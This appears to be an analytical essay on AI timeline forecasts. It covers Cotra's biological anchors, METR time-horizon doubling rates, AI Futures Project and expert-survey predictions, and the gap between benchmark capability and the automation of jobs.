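By 2026, Cotra's forecast of 2052 looked late to most people who follow AI. Scott Alexander looked for the reason in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch later estimated about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes each FLOP 14 times as useful and the second makes it 59,000 times as useful.

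Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Even the study's rate is an efficiency gain of only 68% a year. Later research found much faster progress at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

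Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times higher. According to Alexander, Cotra expected money, hardware and algorithms together to produce growth of 3.6 times a year, but measured growth was 10.7 times. In a simplified calculation, closing the gap takes 20 years at the expected rate and 11 at the measured rate. Cotra's own date was later than the 20-year figure implies because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Crox put Epoch's numbers into a related model and got 2030 for human-level AI.

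Alexander thinks this partly vindicates the method, because correcting one number brings the date close to what informed people now expect. But those people could be wrong, and agreeing with them is a weaker test than seeing when the event happens. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspects that social pressure pushed such reports towards late dates, but admits that this is hard to test. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, and the mistake was in estimating the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. He also expected a change of method to invalidate the calculation, which has not happened so far.

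Faster growth also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the comparison with the brain. If Cotra's estimate of the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by about 5.4 years at her rate of growth but only 2.9 years at the measured rate. The date now depends mainly on how long developers can sustain that growth.

Cotra's anchors are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with newer models requires an adjustment. If algorithms made each FLOP three times as useful every year, Grok 4's training was worth

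5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

in 2020 terms. That is 12 times her adjusted lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the short-horizon one. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low even after Cotra raised it, but the models of 2025 leave the others untested.

### What evolution proves

The evolution anchor, the extreme case, estimates all the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. At roughly 10^4 FLOP a second per animal, with 10^21 animals alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. People sometimes treat this as a ceiling on the computing needed to reproduce human intelligence, because evolution produced it with that much and without planning. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* points out that the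 total leaves out the environment, which an engineer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate.

In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a deeper problem with the argument that engineers with foresight should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Any species that can ask how hard this was for evolution is one in which evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was. If intelligent life arose on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had succeeded there, just as we do. If engineers had to match the search across all trillion planets, not just the one where evolution succeeded, they would need a trillion times 10^41 FLOP, or 10^53.

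How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on a disputed question about probability. Some philosophers hold that our existence is evidence for theories that predict many observers. On that view, intelligence probably evolves easily, and the argument survives. Others hold that we would have found ourselves existing whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so the argument needs evidence that the selection effect cannot explain.

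Octopuses and crows both solve unfamiliar problems, and our last common ancestor with the octopus was probably a simple worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Human observers could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever, so the octopus's abilities suggest that evolving flexible problem-solving from a simple nervous system doesn't take astronomical luck. Language and science might still have required such luck, since they arose only once. AI developers may not need it, because they train their models on the language that people already have.

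### Moravec's paradox and robots

Moravec also noticed that machines do not acquire skills in the same order as people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts or pass an intelligence test like an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

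In 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, turned this into a forecast. The skills that evolution has refined longest should be the last that machines take over, because the brain's design for them is close to the best that biology allows. Machines can overtake people much more easily at mathematics, which our ancestors did not need. On this view, the brain helps predict the order in which skills will be automated, even though machines perform them differently.

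The record since then mostly fits. AI models have reached gold-medal scores on mathematical olympiad problems, while people still clean nearly all offices. In 2020 Cotra listed work that short-horizon networks might largely take over, including customer service, routine coding, research assistance and dexterous factory jobs such as tying knots, gluing and folding. Language models soon became useful for the first three, but the factory jobs have proved much harder to automate.

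In 2025, robots were good at some parts of physical work. Amazon had more than a million in its warehouses, but most of them moved shelves and packages around spaces designed for them. Amazon said its Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, could pick and store about three-quarters of the kinds of item in stock. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes. 1X offered a $20,000 household robot that staff could guide remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots will have improved since, so these cases are better evidence of the order in which machines acquire skills than of what robots still cannot do.

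The evolutionary age of a skill only partly explains how hard it is to automate. Vision is ancient, but by about 2015 neural networks matched people at sorting photographs into categories, years before any machine could write a passable essay. Walking is also an old skill, yet four-legged robots now walk well over rough ground because engineers can train them in simulators for the equivalent of years. In both cases, training data was easy to get in large amounts. There is no comparable stock of recordings of what hands feel when they fold a shirt or strip a cable, and simulators model soft objects poorly.

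Office work should be automated before plumbing whether the main obstacle for robots is a shortage of data or the long evolution of human physical skills, but how long plumbing lasts depends on which it is. If the obstacle is data, companies can pay people to wear cameras and sensor gloves, and every robot they sell will collect more, so physical jobs might follow office jobs within a few years. If it is evolution, ten times as many recordings will bring only modest gains. A forecaster could find out which is nearer the truth by watching whether robots' success rates on unfamiliar objects keep rising as their makers collect more data.

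## Forecasts from trends and from expert opinion

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with the brain can instead plot machines' performance scores against their release dates and extend the line. This method doesn't depend on architecture. The line would continue whether the next model was a larger transformer or an untried design, as long as it improved on the last one at about the usual rate. Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is measured by how long the task takes humans.

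### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the growth might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks in January. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

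Other estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that in April 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project, a small American group that forecasts AI progress, put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

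These rates lead to very different forecasts. In a year, the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The 89-day figure is the least secure because it covers the shortest period and depends most on these long tasks.

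### From two working days to a working month

Sixteen hours is the longest horizon that METR trusted its older tasks to measure, and a working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings,

which is about 10 months at 89 days each, 13.5 months at four months each or 24 months at seven. METR reached the 16-hour limit in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, so the three dates are roughly March 2027, June 2027 and May 2028. Starting instead from a 40-hour week in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months, gives July 2027.

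These dates assume that a 50% success rate is enough. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to that standard soon after METR published its first chart. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would take two more doublings than completing them half the time. Completing them 99% of the time would take 6.6 more than the 50% standard, for a total of ten doublings, or about 29, 40 or 70 months at the three rates. METR expects higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

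Marcus's objection is a good reason to add a year or more to the date, though people's success rate on month-long projects is also below 99%. A model with a 50% success rate can still be useful to an employer who can tell which tasks it does reliably. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

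The dates also assume that a job resembles METR's tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let machines automate every job. METR's tasks cover a narrow range, and its human times are for people new to a project, who work more slowly than colleagues who know it.

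METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If models' horizon in some field is a hundredth of their horizon in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. The November measurements include some work where models lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

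Finally, the calculation assumes that the trend will continue and that developers will have enough computing power to sustain it. METR extends the line as an exponential because this fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and because it has seen no sign of slowing. It points out that a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential early on, so the data cannot show where any levelling would happen.

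### Whether doublings will get faster or slower

Suppose the next doubling takes four months. The first month-long tasks are 3.4 doublings away, and 99% success on them is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the two milestones arrive after about 12 and 26 months. If every doubling takes the same time, they arrive after 13.5 and 40 months. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, they arrive after 15 and 64 months. This disagreement shifts the date when machines first do a month's work in a test by about three months, and the date when they do it reliably by about three years.

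The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get faster. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts use a milestone called the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

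Extrapolating at a constant doubling time gives a later date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is nine doublings longer, which would take until early 2029 at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's date therefore depends on the trend speeding up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about this, and that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

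On 5 November, METR published findings from four of its researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI for research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one.

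Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. For the AI researcher, a simple extrapolation from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

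Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, as saying that Lifland's own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A single report shouldn't usually move a well-supported forecast by three years, so the change suggests that the earlier forecast depended heavily on guesses about how much AI was helping research, and that the new one still does.

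The report is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR measured progress on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication because it considered it proprietary. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed with critics that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, but said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Her 2020 forecast from biological anchors put transformative AI at 2052.

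The cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If AI is causing the speed-up, better models will speed up research further and doublings will get faster, but if the cause is spending, the speed-up will last only while companies can keep spending more.

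Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as he wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that developers could cheaply increase training by reward, which produced much of the recent progress, because they started with very little of it. Suppose a model's basic training costs $100 million and its training by reward costs $1 million. Spending ten times as much on training by reward raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. A second tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and a third to $1.1 billion. Companies can easily pay for the first two increases, but the third makes the whole run more than five times as expensive.

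This is a strong argument that one source of rapid progress will run out. Whether overall progress slows depends on whether researchers find another, as they found training by reward when gains from larger models were getting expensive. METR's November figures do not show a slowdown, but Ord's forecast is for 2027 onwards. Using the models is also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.

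### What happens in real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts confuse tests with work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, which would otherwise make the agents look worse. Extrapolating from general capability scores would give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

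If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, because performance on real tasks has improved far more slowly than the forecasts require.

OpenAI's figures for March to October partly support him. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Roughly fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, with the tasks treated as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take around 19 months to double.

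This calculation is crude, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below the range of the figures. But it suggests how both sides could be right. The agents improved at long tasks about as fast as METR's charts would lead one to expect, but they remained unreliable on short ones. The kind of work may explain these failures better than its length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If agents fail at some kinds of task even when the tasks are short, their overall success rate cannot get close to 100% at any task length.

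Researchers may also have started to give agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's evidence therefore supports his claims about how reliable agents are now better than his claims about how fast they are improving. It counts most against forecasts for work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. The 50% horizon is more relevant to work where someone can easily discard the failures.

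### What experts expect

Surveys let forecasters draw on people who know about obstacles that trend lines don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked whether and when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median probability of 80% that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

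The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). This date is more than twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, but the definition is very demanding. A system that surpassed nine out of ten tax advisers, programmers and architects but only half of psychotherapists would not meet it. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

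AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, uses a different definition. In autumn 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it invited. It asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. These results are now better evidence of how quickly researchers change their minds than of what they currently expect.

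For its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a learned society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. It asked whether current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, not when it would arrive. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce it. Yann LeCun, who thinks that language models learn too little about the physical world, would agree.

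This result conflicts less with the trend forecasts than it seems to. The gains since 2019 came from larger models and also from new methods, such as training by reward, tools like calculators and web search, and better software around the models. Someone who extends METR's line can therefore doubt, like the 76%, that larger versions of today's models will be enough, and still expect researchers to keep inventing new methods at about the same rate. The survey would count against that forecast only if the missing ideas were much harder to find than those of the past seven years.

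Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, defines its milestones in more detail. In July 2026 its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn an old video game quickly. The stronger one also requires it to pass a harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. The four-year gap is probably due in large part to the model car, since robots lag behind programs that work with text. A system could meet either definition and still be unable to do a given job.

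### The record of earlier forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

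In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and those that had already failed. This range may be popular because it is close enough to be interesting but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The forecasts of 2027 and 2028, by contrast, can be checked shortly.

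More recent forecasts of test results have mostly been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but the best model reached 50% in June 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models did so unofficially in July 2025.

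Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI speeds up research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic is about 2 times.

The AI Futures Project has forecast some developments too early and others too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, which they revised to about 75% in July. By November they thought the speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their record is easier to judge than most because they published numbers.

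Forecasts of when machines would do well at well-defined problems have recently tended to be too late, while forecasts of when they would take over whole occupations have tended to be too early. Simon's prediction and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists are examples of the second error. This matters for current forecasts because the AI Futures Project predicts when AI will be able to do all white-collar work using METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, which comes from well-defined tests.

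### From capability to jobs

AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which are 10 and 69 years later than the corresponding dates for every task. The gap does not reflect expected delays in adoption, because AI Impacts told respondents in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

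The gap makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, so they may have pictured obstacles that the word "task" does not suggest. They may also believe that a job is more than its tasks, for example because someone has to decide which tasks need doing. Either way, the same community gave dates about seventy years apart for nearly the same achievement, so a forecaster should not rely heavily on either date.

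AI replaces workers later still, after employers have adopted it, and most of the forecasts from trends and surveys leave this step out. Even the automated coder does not imply layoffs, because its definition covers only which a company would give up if it had to choose between its engineers and AI. A company that can have both may well keep both. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. For the automated coder, the answer would have to be 100%. The choice is hypothetical, but repeating the question would show how quickly the value of the machines is catching up with that of colleagues.

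Revenue is a better measure of adoption because it measures what customers pay for. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated that the leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, which is close to the present output of the world economy. Growth must slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in about 2038. However, nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to replacing most skilled workers.

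A forecaster who thinks machines need a human-like architecture to reach human-level performance should trust different trends from one who doesn't, and there is evidence that should change the mind of each.

| View | Forecast it supports | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like architecture is necessary for expert performance in most skilled work | Progress on tests will continue, but machines will not replace most skilled workers until researchers discover how to reproduce what today's systems lack. This could take decades, and present trends cannot date it. | Systems without those human-like features do unfamiliar, month-long work as reliably as experts in many occupations, including work that is hard to check. |
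| Human-like architecture is unnecessary | Trends in performance are the best guide. Machines could do most desk work within a few years, and replacement will then depend on cost, law and customers. | Reliability on real work stays flat for several years while test scores keep rising, or only systems with more human-like features improve on it. |
| Human-like architecture is necessary for some tasks | Machines will soon do much work whose results are easy to check. Work that depends on a body, on judgement or on learning over months will take longer, so many jobs will change before they disappear. | Systems without those features improve as fast on these harder tasks as on easily checked ones, or systems that have them do no better. |
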